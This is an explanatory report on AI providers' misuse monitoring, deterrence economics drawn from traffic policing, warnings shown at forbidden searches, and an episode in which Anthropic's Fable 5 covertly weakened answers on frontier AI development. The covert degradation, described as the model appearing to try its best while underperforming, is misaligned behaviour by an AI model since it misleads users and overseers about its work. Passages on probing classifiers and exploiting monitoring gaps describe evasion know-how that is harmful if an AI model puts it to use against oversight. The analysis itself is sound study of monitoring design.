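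Both companies changed the wording and the data arrangements together, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Control over the data still looks more important than the wording. Anthropic's June page already reassured customers about who could read the data and when, but evidently this didn't satisfy enough of them. Moving the records into a bank's own storage could also release the bank from its contracts, which a gentler explanation couldn't do.

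The customers' published statements fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence because Anthropic chose them. Wells Fargo praised an arrangement in which "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". Anthropic had also found customers to praise the June rule. Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* preserves statements from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief welcomed Anthropic's transparency about "data handling and retention". Databricks was testing OpenAI's alternative by August, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites. In September, Stripe praised Anthropic's new system for letting Stripe keep the logs itself.

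Anthropic says it designed the new system with advice from more than 100 customers and talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100. These figures don't show how many companies went on to use the system. A rise in Fable's business use after September would also be hard to interpret, because eligible customers could use the model for a time without any data retention. Fable 5 had also launched with a hidden safeguard, so some of the discontent that summer may have been unrelated to stored data.

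Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to give way. PYMNTS notes that the company earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, and OpenAI had just offered those businesses an alternative. A person using a chatbot at home has much less influence. Neither system covers personal accounts, and a better-worded notice wouldn't give their users the control that the banks obtained.

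### When the buyer is not the person monitored

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, someone who works for the bank, rather than for Anthropic, reads an employee's flagged conversations. This protects the bank's secrets but doesn't necessarily benefit its employees. An employee might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic read her conversations, because Anthropic can close an account but her employer can dismiss her.

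In autumn 2026 Anthropic also introduced smart reports, a tool that lets employers examine how their staff use Claude. It is meant for studying costs and adoption rather than finding misuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, an administrator chooses a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts. The administrator can then open summaries of individual sessions, ranked by cost, and see how many sessions produced nothing usable.

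The tool is off by default and hides employees' names. If the company's owner-level administrators allow it, someone viewing a report can reveal the names, and the system logs each time this happens. Sessions about restricted topics, such as health, union activity or whistleblowing, are counted in totals but not summarised. This safeguard depends on Claude recognising the topic. In a team of four, a summary may identify an employee even without a name. Anthropic tells employers not to use the reports to judge individuals or make employment decisions, but doesn't explain in its guide how it would find out if they did.

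The guide also explains how administrators can switch on, share and delete reports, but it doesn't include a step for telling staff. Employers already had access to much of this material. Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) had announced a way for organisations to retrieve usage data and content automatically. Smart reports make the content far easier to use, because a team leader can receive a written analysis instead of raw transcripts.

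Anthropic describes the tool as a way to "understand adoption and plan your investment in Claude". In *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, Wilkins (2026) predicts that office workers will hate the company for it. He mentions that Anthropic promises to anonymise sessions, but not that the tool is off by default or that some topics are restricted. He quotes no employees, so his article is evidence of how a critic framed the tool rather than of how staff received it.

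Sales figures wouldn't show whether employees accept the monitoring, because the customer is the employer, who receives reports on the employees' conversations. Steady use wouldn't show it either, since an employee who objects may have no other approved AI tool to switch to. Someone would have to ask employees, as researchers have done with other kinds of workplace monitoring.

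## Does announcing detection deter misuse or help people avoid it?

Most of the companies that objected to Anthropic's storage rule had no wish to misuse its models. But a provider's notices also reach the few people who want to misuse its models, and they can use a notice to judge their risk of being caught. Whether it deters them depends on what they already believed about that risk and how easily they can carry out the same plan where the provider isn't monitoring. The best evidence comes from traffic enforcement. In Belgium, announced speed checks deterred some drivers, while in India drunk drivers quickly learned to avoid unannounced checkpoints that stayed in one place.

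### Benefit, risk and penalty

In the standard economic account of deterrence, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If *x* is the benefit of an offence, *p* the chance of detection as the person sees it, and *T* the cost of the penalty, she offends when

*x* > *pT*.

Suppose a user would gain 3 units of value from a forbidden use and lose 10 if penalized. She goes ahead only if she thinks the chance of detection is below 30%.

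She may learn from a notice about a penalty she hadn't expected, but the notice mostly changes her estimate of *p*, the probability of detection. Whether that estimate rises or falls depends on what she believed before. Suppose a provider detects 40% of such uses and accurately tells people so. A user who had assumed that nobody was looking now faces an expected penalty of 4 and gives up the idea. If the provider detects only 20%, an equally accurate notice can backfire. A user who had imagined staff reading half of all chats would lower her expected penalty from 5 to 2.

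The angry reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 post suggests that many ChatGPT users had underestimated the chance of review, so disclosure would have raised *p* for them. But most of them were presumably not planning misuse, and people who are planning it may have thought harder about the risk.

A higher penalty lowers the detection rate needed to deter misuse. If *T* doubles to 20, a rate just above 15% is enough to deter the same user. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), a theoretical paper, explains why offences still need not fall. Unless the people in charge have committed to a level of monitoring, they can take advantage of the higher penalty by checking less often. By this logic, a provider that starts mentioning the police in its notice while cutting its review team might deter no more misuse than before.

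### Should a provider name what it covers?

Police who can't patrol every road have to decide whether to reveal which ones they patrol. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding as a metaphor for the problem of how much to tell pupils about the content of a test. The argument is easiest to follow with the invented user above.

Suppose monitoring covers a fixed share of the topics where misuse is possible, and catches all misuse on the covered topics and none on the others. A vague notice gives only the share covered, while a specific notice names the covered topics.

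| Share of topics covered | Expected cost under a vague notice | What a vague notice deters | What a specific notice deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | Nothing | Offences on the covered 20% |
| 40% | 4 | All offences | Offences on the covered 40% |

When monitoring covers 20% of topics, a vague notice deters nobody, because the expected penalty of 2 is less than the benefit of 3. Naming the covered topics raises the expected penalty on them to 10, which deters offences there. At 40% coverage, a vague notice deters everyone, and a specific one would lose deterrence on the other 60% of topics without gaining any elsewhere. The better choice switches from a specific notice to a vague one at 30% coverage, which is the benefit divided by the penalty.

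This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that all offenders are alike, which is why a vague notice deters either everyone or no one. The second is that they know the true overall coverage. Few users could know it, and a vague notice could deter people at 20% coverage as long as they believed the figure was 40%. The third is that a person who gives up an offence on one topic doesn't commit it on another.

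The right amount of detail depends on the offender. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated for people who find the desired behaviour hard, so pupils who struggle to learn should be told exactly what the test requires. The closest equivalent in misuse monitoring is a determined offender, who gives up a lot by complying. If the penalty is 10, a general 20% risk of being caught stops a curious user who would gain 1, but someone who would gain 8 will ignore any risk below 80%.

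### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, asked how police should concentrate their efforts when the public knows where they are doing so. They imagine 100 people, of whom 50 always obey the law and 50 will offend unless they are sure of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 willing offenders offend. If the police instead announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else, only the 25 willing offenders with blue eyes still offend, so the same number of checks prevents half the crime.

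They also show that Lazear's version, in which everything outside the announced area goes unchecked, is not generally the best policy. The police may do better by monitoring everywhere to some extent, and they needn't check everyone in the announced area. In the earlier example with 20% coverage, the provider could name 60% of the topics and check a random third of the conversations on them. The expected penalty would be about 3.3, which is just enough to deter. The same amount of checking would prevent offences on 60% of the topics instead of 20%.

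The gain disappears if offenders can easily change groups. That can't happen in the example, where the groups are based on eye colour, but drivers can sometimes change groups by taking another road.

Traffic police in the Belgian province of East Flanders used a similar method between 2000 and 2003. They announced in newspapers, on the radio and online that they would check a particular stretch of road during a six-hour period. They didn't reveal which direction of traffic they would check, for how long, or where the radar would be. They usually hid the radar so that drivers couldn't slow down beside it and then speed up again. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that a driver had a 20% to 24% chance of being monitored on an announced stretch, and less than 2% otherwise.

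The announcements reduced the share of drivers who were speeding by between 1.9% and 18.7%, depending on the road and the statistical method. At the top of that range, the share fell from 5.4% of drivers to 4.4%. The lowest estimates, for a short road to the port of Ghent, can't be distinguished from no effect. These reductions are modest for a more than tenfold increase in risk. However, the records don't show which drivers had heard an announcement, and the effect on those who had may have been larger.

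The police fixed their schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically, so they probably weren't choosing times when people would have slowed down anyway. The study's evidence on displacement is weaker because the radar recorded speeds only where it was running. Eeckhout and colleagues doubt that many drivers changed their route, because the alternatives were slow country roads and driving 20 km/h slower on the motorway added only about three minutes over 40 kilometres.

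### What drunk drivers learned in Rajasthan

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had better alternatives. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints, conducted with the state police in 2010 and 2011. The researchers assigned 147 police stations to hold checkpoints and 76 to a control group. Before the assignment, each station's chief ranked the three best local places for catching drunk drivers.

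At 75 stations, the police then held every check at the best of the three places, on the same day each week where possible. At the other 72, the checkpoint moved at random among all three. Checks ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. Drivers had almost no experience of such checks, and surveyors saw one on only seven of the 925 nights they spent in control areas.

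The table compares both arrangements with the control group, except in the third row. The accident and death figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it.

| | Fixed site | Rotating sites |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time accidents | No significant change | Down 35% |
| Night-time deaths | No significant change | Down 36% |
| Effect of one extra check a week on drunk drivers caught per night | About 0.5 fewer | Almost none |
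| Drunk drivers caught at the second-best place in a final check | Down 32% | Down 63% |

The result for accidents at rotating sites is solid, but the result for deaths is less certain. The estimates for fixed sites are also imprecise, so the trial doesn't rule out some benefit there. The study's abstract attributes smaller reductions to rotating sites, of 17% in accidents and 25% in deaths. But *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL, shows that those figures cover fixed and rotating sites together.

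The third row of the table shows that drivers were learning. In an earlier version of *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) looked separately at the first two weeks. With one check a week, fixed sites caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones, as the police would expect, since the fixed sites were their best locations. With two or more checks a week, that advantage had already disappeared. Accidents didn't clearly fall around the fixed sites, so many of the drunk drivers no longer caught there had probably changed roads rather than stayed sober.

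But the limits of drivers' knowledge helped the police. At the end of the campaign, the police held one check at each station's second-best place. Stations with fixed sites had never used that place before, yet they caught about a third fewer drunk drivers there than control stations did. Banerjee and colleagues think drivers who met a checkpoint on one road expected others on the next. Their model of drivers' beliefs suggests that people were more willing to take the risk on the third road, where they had expected few checks.

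Banerjee and colleagues estimate that this caution lasted about 39 days on the unchecked second road, and J-PAL says that the effect of the whole programme faded over about 91 days.

The checkpoints also deterred people who weren't drunk. Duflo and colleagues found that the campaign reduced the number of vehicles passing the checkpoint locations by 28%, although drunk drivers probably made up only 2% or 3% of traffic. Some of the sober drivers who stayed away may not have had a licence, and others may have wanted to avoid delays or harassment. If an AI provider drove away legitimate users on that scale, the chilling effect would be serious.

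The police didn't announce where they would be at either kind of site, so the trial shows what happens when drivers can work out the pattern for themselves. The researchers considered testing a public announcement but couldn't be sure that every driver would hear it in time, so they simulated one instead. In the simulation, the best available campaign reduced drunk driving by 67% without an announcement and by 72% with one. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about such campaigns, the reductions were 97% and practically 100%.

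All these figures come from a model of drivers' beliefs, and the researchers admit that the near-100% result comes from applying the model far from its original setting. The announcement in the model reveals only that a campaign has begun. Even for drivers with accurate beliefs, the best plan without an announcement kept a tenth of the checks on the two less popular roads, because drivers would otherwise have known that those roads had no police and moved there immediately.

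### From roads to conversations

An AI provider has one large advantage over the police in Rajasthan because its software can score every conversation. But each classifier looks for particular harms and misses some cases, and a limited number of people review what it flags. A would-be offender cares about the chance that this process ends in a penalty. If a provider tells her only that it checks every conversation, she may think that chance is close to 100% when it is much lower.

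Coverage also varies by topic. As with roads and eye colours in Lazear's model, whether it is safe to name the well-covered topics depends on whether people can switch to less-covered ones. Telling someone who wants to make a biological weapon that the provider concentrates on biological weapons rather than spam gives little away, because spam is no substitute for what she wants. But learning that one product, type of account or language has weaker monitoring could help her, since she could make the same request there.

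She can also go to another company's model, and the public is then safer only if that model is at least as well protected. The Belgian police had less reason to worry about this because drivers had no equally fast road to switch to.

The penalty is often weaker online as well. A drunk driver caught in Rajasthan lost the vehicle for at least a day and usually paid a fine of about $50. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers dreaded meeting the police far more than they valued the drive. A banned chatbot user may need only another account, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second one. Even certain detection won't deter someone who gains more from misuse than they lose from a ban. The prospect of arrest, or of losing a job because an employer's account is suspended, would be a much stronger deterrent. The same notice could therefore deter a bank employee but have very little effect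 on an anonymous user of a free account.

A chatbot user can also try several requests in a few minutes, whereas a driver in Rajasthan could test perhaps one road a night, at the risk of arrest. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of producing a flag, ten attempts would produce at least one flag 89% of the time. This would deter someone who knew that flags counted against her account. If each flag led only to a refusal, she would lose almost nothing and learn a little each time about what the system allows. Anthropic has cited the danger of such probing as a reason to hide a safeguard.

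A simple notice should work best on people with little to gain from misuse. Suppose a curious user would gain 1 from a forbidden answer and face a penalty of 10 if caught. If she thinks the chance of detection is 2%, her expected penalty is 0.2, so she asks. A notice that raises her estimate to 20% raises the expected penalty to 2, so she doesn't. Someone who would gain 8 asks in either case. Trials that show a warning when someone makes a forbidden request can test part of this prediction, although it is hard to tell from a single request how determined a person is.

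Curious users, whom a notice can deter, may see a sentence on the screen but are unlikely to study a technical report about classifiers. Determined users have a reason to study it. More technical detail might therefore add little deterrence among curious users while giving useful information to determined ones, whom a notice can't deter.

### Existence, thresholds and gaps

The Belgian police let drivers know that the risk of being caught had risen without telling them enough to avoid the radar. An AI provider could likewise announce that it monitors for misuse, what concerns it most and what may happen to offenders, without disclosing the exact threshold at which a classifier flags something or the cases the classifier tends to miss.

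Drivers who know the ticketing threshold for speeding may slow down only enough to stay below it. The limit on the Belgian motorways was 120 km/h, but the police systematically issued tickets only from 136 km/h. When Eeckhout and colleagues calculated the benefits of enforcement, they assumed that a deterred driver would slow down to 135 km/h rather than to the legal limit.

A published classifier threshold would be less useful to an offender than that, because a chatbot user, unlike a driver with a speedometer, can't see her own score and so can't tell how close she is to the limit. Detailed examples of requests that narrowly escaped a flag would help an offender more, but similar examples would also help a nurse or a security researcher who wants to know whether her work is likely to cause trouble. To meet part of that need without showing anyone how to avoid a flag, a provider can describe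 consequences instead, for example by promising that a single mistaken flag won't close an account.

Publishing gaps in monitoring is more dangerous than publishing thresholds, because people can exploit a gap without having to measure their behavior against a limit. If a provider announced that it didn't monitor a certain product, the perceived risk of detection there would fall to zero, and people could move to it immediately. In the Indian trial, the second road stayed safer for a time even though the police had never checked it, because drivers didn't know it was unchecked.

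This might tempt a provider to claim more monitoring than it does. Eeckhout and colleagues mention a theory in criminology that a crackdown works partly as a bluff, because people overestimate the risk of being caught after the police have gone. Lawrence Sherman, a proponent of the theory, recommended secretly reducing policing after well-publicised crackdowns, but warned that the bluff could stop working if overused. Banerjee and colleagues raise the possibility of publicising campaigns that the police never carry out, but point out that citizens would come to expect this.

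An exaggerated monitoring notice on an AI service would probably fail first with the people it was meant to stop, because someone who tests the system repeatedly can discover within an afternoon that nothing happens. The nurse, who never tests it, would go on believing the notice and might not ask her questions about overdoses.

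## What happened when an AI company hid a safeguard from its users?

In June 2026, Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, came with a safeguard that weakened some answers about building AI models without telling the user. Researchers found a description of it in a technical document and objected within hours. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever the safeguard acted.

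### What the safeguard did

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

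The announcement didn't mention the safeguard on building AI models. Anthropic described it in the 319-page system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. The company has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original, which settles several points on which press accounts differ.

The safeguard targeted "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, systems for training a model across many machines, and machine learning chip design. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described the limits more broadly as applying to AI research, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* included debugging AI code among the affected tasks.

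Engadget also incorrectly reported that Fable 5 secretly passed requests to a weaker model and that Anthropic's documentation didn't disclose the restriction. The original card disclosed the restriction, and according to it, Fable 5 itself would answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three kinds of method for this: changing the prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of specially trained weights.

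Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The estimate covered all affected traffic, so it doesn't show how many of those requests were legitimate.

The two percentages are also less reassuring for the affected organisations than they look. Suppose 1,000 organisations each send 1,000 requests, and all the affected requests come from one of them. Then 0.03% of the total is 300 requests, or 30% of that organisation's traffic. If that organisation sent ten times as many requests as each of the others, the share would be about 3%. A few customers might therefore have encountered the safeguard every day without knowing, even though most never would.

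### Objections and reversal

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected on launch day to a model becoming less capable without him being notified. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he said he found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them, and asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the hidden version "shockingly hostile".

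Goldman's 10 June article already included an apology from Anthropic, which said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". By the next day the company had published a fuller explanation and revised the system card. It announced that flagged requests in its apps would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API, through which other software calls the model, would receive a reason for each refusal.

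Anthropic launched visible safeguards and a hidden one in the same model on the same day, which allows a rare comparison. The hidden safeguard caused much more anger, even though the visible ones almost certainly acted far more often. Anthropic had deliberately made the visible safeguards broad and said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions, whereas it expected the hidden one to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

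Secrecy probably explains much of that difference, but not all of it. The hidden safeguard restricted the critics' own profession, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in restricting it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Showing users a notice doesn't resolve that complaint. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

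Anthropic has also given different reasons for the restriction in different places. Its revised *System Card* (2026) gives the main concern as the risk that other developers might build dangerous systems sooner and without adequate safeguards. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's page for developers, says that its commercial terms restrict help with "competing AI models". The two reasons are compatible, but a reader of the developer page would reasonably conclude that Anthropic was protecting its business.

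### Why hide it?

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people who keep testing it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be narrower.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the drawback of a visible safeguard more fully, using the cybersecurity classifiers as its example. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, accepting false positives so that a person who gets slightly past the limit still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If offenders can't tell when the safeguard has acted, the provider can use a narrower margin and interfere with fewer legitimate users.

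The commentator thezvi partly accepts this reasoning in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks the hidden version was the most user-friendly one that met Anthropic's requirements, if judged only by the answers people received. He also reports that Anthropic was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, who can ignore its terms of service and replace a banned account.

The argument is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published false-positive rates for a hidden and a visible version of the same safeguard. A hidden safeguard also works best if its intended target doesn't notice the weaker answers, and a well-equipped rival laboratory that routinely tests code and models seems more likely to notice than a student. Anthropic had also told such laboratories what to suspect by disclosing the safeguard in the system card.

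### What a hidden change does to everyone else

A person who uses Fable 5 in research needs to know which model produced each result, and even visible switches between models made this hard to tell. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find which model had done the work. It also reports that, in one set of long agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% where Opus 4.8 had taken over.

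The two groups had different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of switching. But the testers could at least report the groups separately. If the safeguard had weakened Fable 5's own answers without leaving a record, they would have had to publish a single combined figure for the model's ability.

Hidden changes can also make errors harder to trace. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic was concerned about signs of distress in the model and reports that the launched version didn't increase them, but it doesn't say whether the reasoning failures had stopped. An engineer who paid full price for Fable 5 and received faulty reasoning might look for the error in her own code, or build on the answer without noticing the error.

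The most common complaint was that users could no longer trust a bad answer to be an ordinary mistake. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says a model might look as if it is "trying its best" while deliberately performing below its ability. How reasonable this suspicion is depends on how often the safeguard acts on a user's requests. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's ordinary answers are poor, and all weakened answers are poor. If the safeguard acts on 0.03% of a user's requests, it accounts for fewer than 1% of the poor answers they get. If it acts on 3%, it accounts for about 38%.

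A general user would therefore be wrong to blame the safeguard for a bad recipe or a broken spreadsheet. An engineer who trains language models would have good reason to wonder whether it had affected her results, but she couldn't tell from what she saw on screen. According to thezvi, many people on X confidently claimed that the true rate was much higher than 0.03%, but Anthropic had designed the safeguard so that they couldn't check.

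He also points out, in Anthropic's favour, that every AI company limits its models in ways users can't see, for example by training them to avoid sexual content. But a limit created in training is part of the model that everyone receives, so outsiders can test for it. If a safeguard changes the model only for selected requests, the version outsiders test may differ from the one a particular customer gets. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses this case to argue that companies should offer guarantees about how a model runs when it answers, as well as about how they trained it.

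### The user who was wrongly flagged

Both arguments look different to someone the classifier has misjudged. For example, a hospital engineer might use several machines at once to train a model that reads scans, and her request could resemble the distributed training that Anthropic wanted to restrict.

When the safeguard is visible, a user sees that Opus 4.8 has answered instead of Fable 5. She may be annoyed, but she can allow for the weaker answer, try another tool or report the mistake. If the safeguard is hidden, she gets a poor answer under Fable 5's name and can't appeal because she doesn't know that a safeguard changed the answer.

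The hidden safeguard would still be better for users overall if it made far fewer mistakes than a visible one and each mistake did little damage. Suppose a visible version wrongly flags ten times as many people, and each of them loses five minutes. The hidden version does less total harm only if each person it wrongly flags loses less than 50 minutes. An engineer could easily lose more than that looking for a bug she didn't write. This comparison also leaves out people the safeguard never affected but who spend time wondering whether it did.

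Hiding the action also deprives the provider of complaints. Anthropic said its hidden safeguard had very few false positives, but the people best placed to report one couldn't know it had happened. Staff could have reviewed a sample of the flagged requests, perhaps using the records Anthropic had begun to keep for 30 days. But a reviewer who sees a request for distributed training may not know that it is for a hospital. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users of its apps to report mistakes, gave API customers an appeal form, and said these reports would help it adjust the classifiers.

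### Three kinds of secrecy

The dispute conflated three things a provider can hide. A provider can keep any one of them secret while at least partly disclosing the others.

| What the provider may hide | Fable 5 at launch | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| That the monitoring exists | In the system card, but not in the announcement | In the system card and on help pages |
| That it acted on this request | Hidden | A notice in the apps, or a stated reason on the API |
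| How it detects | Examples of restricted work, but no thresholds | Examples of restricted work, but no thresholds |

Anthropic had published the safeguard's existence, its purpose and the kinds of method it might use to weaken answers. Engadget nevertheless treated the case as undisclosed monitoring, which would have been more serious. Anthropic's failure on this point was to leave the safeguard out of its launch announcement, which described three visible safeguards and gave readers no reason to suspect a hidden one.

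The reversal changed whether users learn that the safeguard has acted. Anthropic's argument for hiding this was about protecting the detection method, since each notice reveals a little about what the classifier flags. A provider that discloses its actions therefore can't keep its method completely secret, but it can limit what each notice reveals. For example, the API names the category of a refused request but not the classifier's score or threshold. The Belgian traffic police made a similar choice when they hid the radar but still sent speeding drivers a ticket.

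Anthropic has since begun discouraging probing in another way, by charging API users for certain requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those about frontier AI development. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price, a refused request of 400 tokens would cost less than half a cent, and one of 500,000 tokens would cost about $5. The hospital engineer would also have to pay if the classifier misclassified her work.

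### Did false positives rise after the reversal?

Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. The company hasn't released a false-positive rate for this category from before or after the change, so the public can't tell whether false positives increased.

Other events also make a comparison difficult. On 12 June, a day after the fuller explanation appeared, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because of a US government export order. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. If a programmer noticed more interruptions in July, that classifier could have been the cause.

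By September, Anthropic was describing frontier AI development as one of the categories with the fewest mistakes. Its developer page refers to "low volumes of false positives", while Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* refers to the lowest false-positive rates. Neither gives a number. A safeguard that affects very little traffic would likely produce few false positives even if a high proportion of its flags were wrong. Anthropic still warns developers that harmless machine-learning work can trigger a refusal.

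The other visible safeguards later became narrower. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced switches on biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The biology reduction was large partly because Anthropic had initially blocked almost all biology queries. Still, these changes suggest that a visible safeguard can be narrowed after launch.

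Anthropic has not published a count of complaints. Among the critics, thezvi considered the matter mostly solved. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

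## Do warnings shown at the moment of a prohibited request work?

After Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible, users saw a notice as soon as it acted on a request. Google and other companies have long shown similar notices to people who search for child sexual abuse material, and researchers have compared different wordings and recorded what people did next. These studies are the closest field evidence on how chatbot warnings might affect users, because in both cases software detects a forbidden request and shows the user a message within seconds.

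Most of the warnings changed some people's behavior. A new message on Google Search reduced repeat searches by about four percentage points, and warnings in small experiments turned away many more people. Surveillance banners shortened computer intrusions but didn't make intruders leave immediately. No study could track whether people switched to another service, so the reductions may overstate how many gave up.

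### A new message on Google Search

Google shows a box above the results when its systems classify a search as seeking child sexual abuse material. From August 2024 to January 2025, about 20 million searches a month triggered the box. That figure includes false positives, such as searches by people following a news story. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied what happened when Google rewrote the message in the box.

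The old message mainly explained how to report the material. The new one warned that the material was illegal and harmful and that seeking it had serious consequences, but it most prominently featured confidential, anonymous help. Google planned the new message with ten outside specialists.

Eleven regions switched to the new message on 12 February 2025. The main analysis left out the United Kingdom, where the old box already had a help button, and South Korea, where Google had found no suitable service to link to. Umbach and colleagues compared the other nine countries with five European countries where Google never showed a box. Google filtered abuse material out of the results in both groups. The study therefore measured what a better message adds when the request already fails, as it usually does when a chatbot refuses.

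The researchers counted how often a session with one flagged search included another. They compared the change in the nine countries with the change in the other five. For example, if the share of sessions with a repeat search fell from 40% to 35% in the nine countries and from 40% to 39% elsewhere, they would credit the new message with four points. The actual estimate was 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.0. The new message therefore prevented a repeat search in about one flagged session in 26.

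This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the new message. Umbach and colleagues had only about three weeks of earlier data to check this. In March, news of a former Danish politician's arrest probably led many people to search once, which distorted the comparison for about two weeks. When the researchers compared only European countries, the estimate rose to 5.6 points. They recommend that companies randomise such changes. Google employees led the study, and some of the other authors work for organisations behind the help services.

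The 3.8 points are the difference between two messages, not the effect of showing a warning instead of none. Google also changed the emphasis, layout and links together, so the study can't show whether people stopped because they were more frightened or because they saw an offer of help.

Few people took up the offer at once. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a help button, so most people who stopped searching probably did so without opening a help page. In the United Kingdom, which already had a button for the same service, the rate rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that presentation alone can greatly affect whether people notice an offer.

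### Nine messages on a Tor search engine

In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested wording more directly. They worked with Ahmia, a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that conceals its users' identities. Ahmia blocks any search containing one of 1,281 listed terms and shows a page that links to an anonymous self-help programme.

For 70 days in autumn 2025, Ahmia used nine versions of the text on that page. One was a neutral description of the programme. The other eight were a negative and a positive version of each of four themes: the law, harm to children, how easy it is to get help, and the reader's own distress. For example, the negative legal text mentioned the risk of arrest and job loss, while the positive one presented help as a way to reduce those risks. These pairs come close to a pure test of framing because both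 versions make a similar point and offer the same help.

Ahmia normally showed one version of the warning all day, but on every tenth day it chose among the nine versions at random. It showed 162,873 warnings over seven such days. The neutral text had a click rate of 12.17%. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report the results for the other versions as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of clicks divided by the number of warnings that got no click. The odds for those versions were 1.12 to 1.76 times the odds for the neutral text.

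| Version | Share of warnings that led to a click on help |
|---|---|
| Old page, before the campaign | 8.73% |
| New page, neutral text | 12.17% |
| New page, weakest of the other eight texts | About 13% |
| New page, strongest text (harm to children, negative) | About 20% |

Much of the improvement came without persuasive wording. The old page offered several links in separate panels, while the new one put the self-help programme first. Across the whole campaign, the click rate averaged 15.67%, seven points above the old page, and the new page achieved about half of that gain with neutral text. A provider that tested a gentler notice and a cleaner layout together could easily overestimate the effect of the wording.

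The theme of a message mattered more than whether its framing was positive or negative, which made only a modest difference. In an earlier survey, people had rated messages about control and distress as the most likely to make someone seek help. But on Ahmia, the distress messages did worst of the eight and the harm messages did best. People's opinions about a hypothetical notice may therefore not predict well how users will respond to a real one.

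The campaign had no detectable effect on the number of forbidden searches. The odds that a search would trigger a warning were 0.92 times as high after the launch (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13), so the data can't rule out a substantial fall or a modest rise. Ahmia also keeps no record linking one person's searches, so its daily total included everyone's first search, which they made before seeing the message. A fall in repeat searches like the one on Google could easily have gone unnoticed.

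Forbidden searches on Ahmia had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024, while the site's total traffic doubled. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that earlier blocking and warnings had left less room for improvement. But some people may have learned that Ahmia blocked the results they wanted and gone elsewhere.

### Tracing, illegality and offers of help

Some experiments have compared a warning with no warning. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, built a real fitness website in Australia and advertised it to men aged 18 to 30. The site carried an advertisement for a fake pornography site that claimed to show women just over the legal age, which the researchers used as a lawful substitute for abuse material. Of the 419 men who clicked on the advertisement, some went straight to the fake site's entrance page, and the others first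 saw one of four full-screen warnings. None of the men knew they were in a study.

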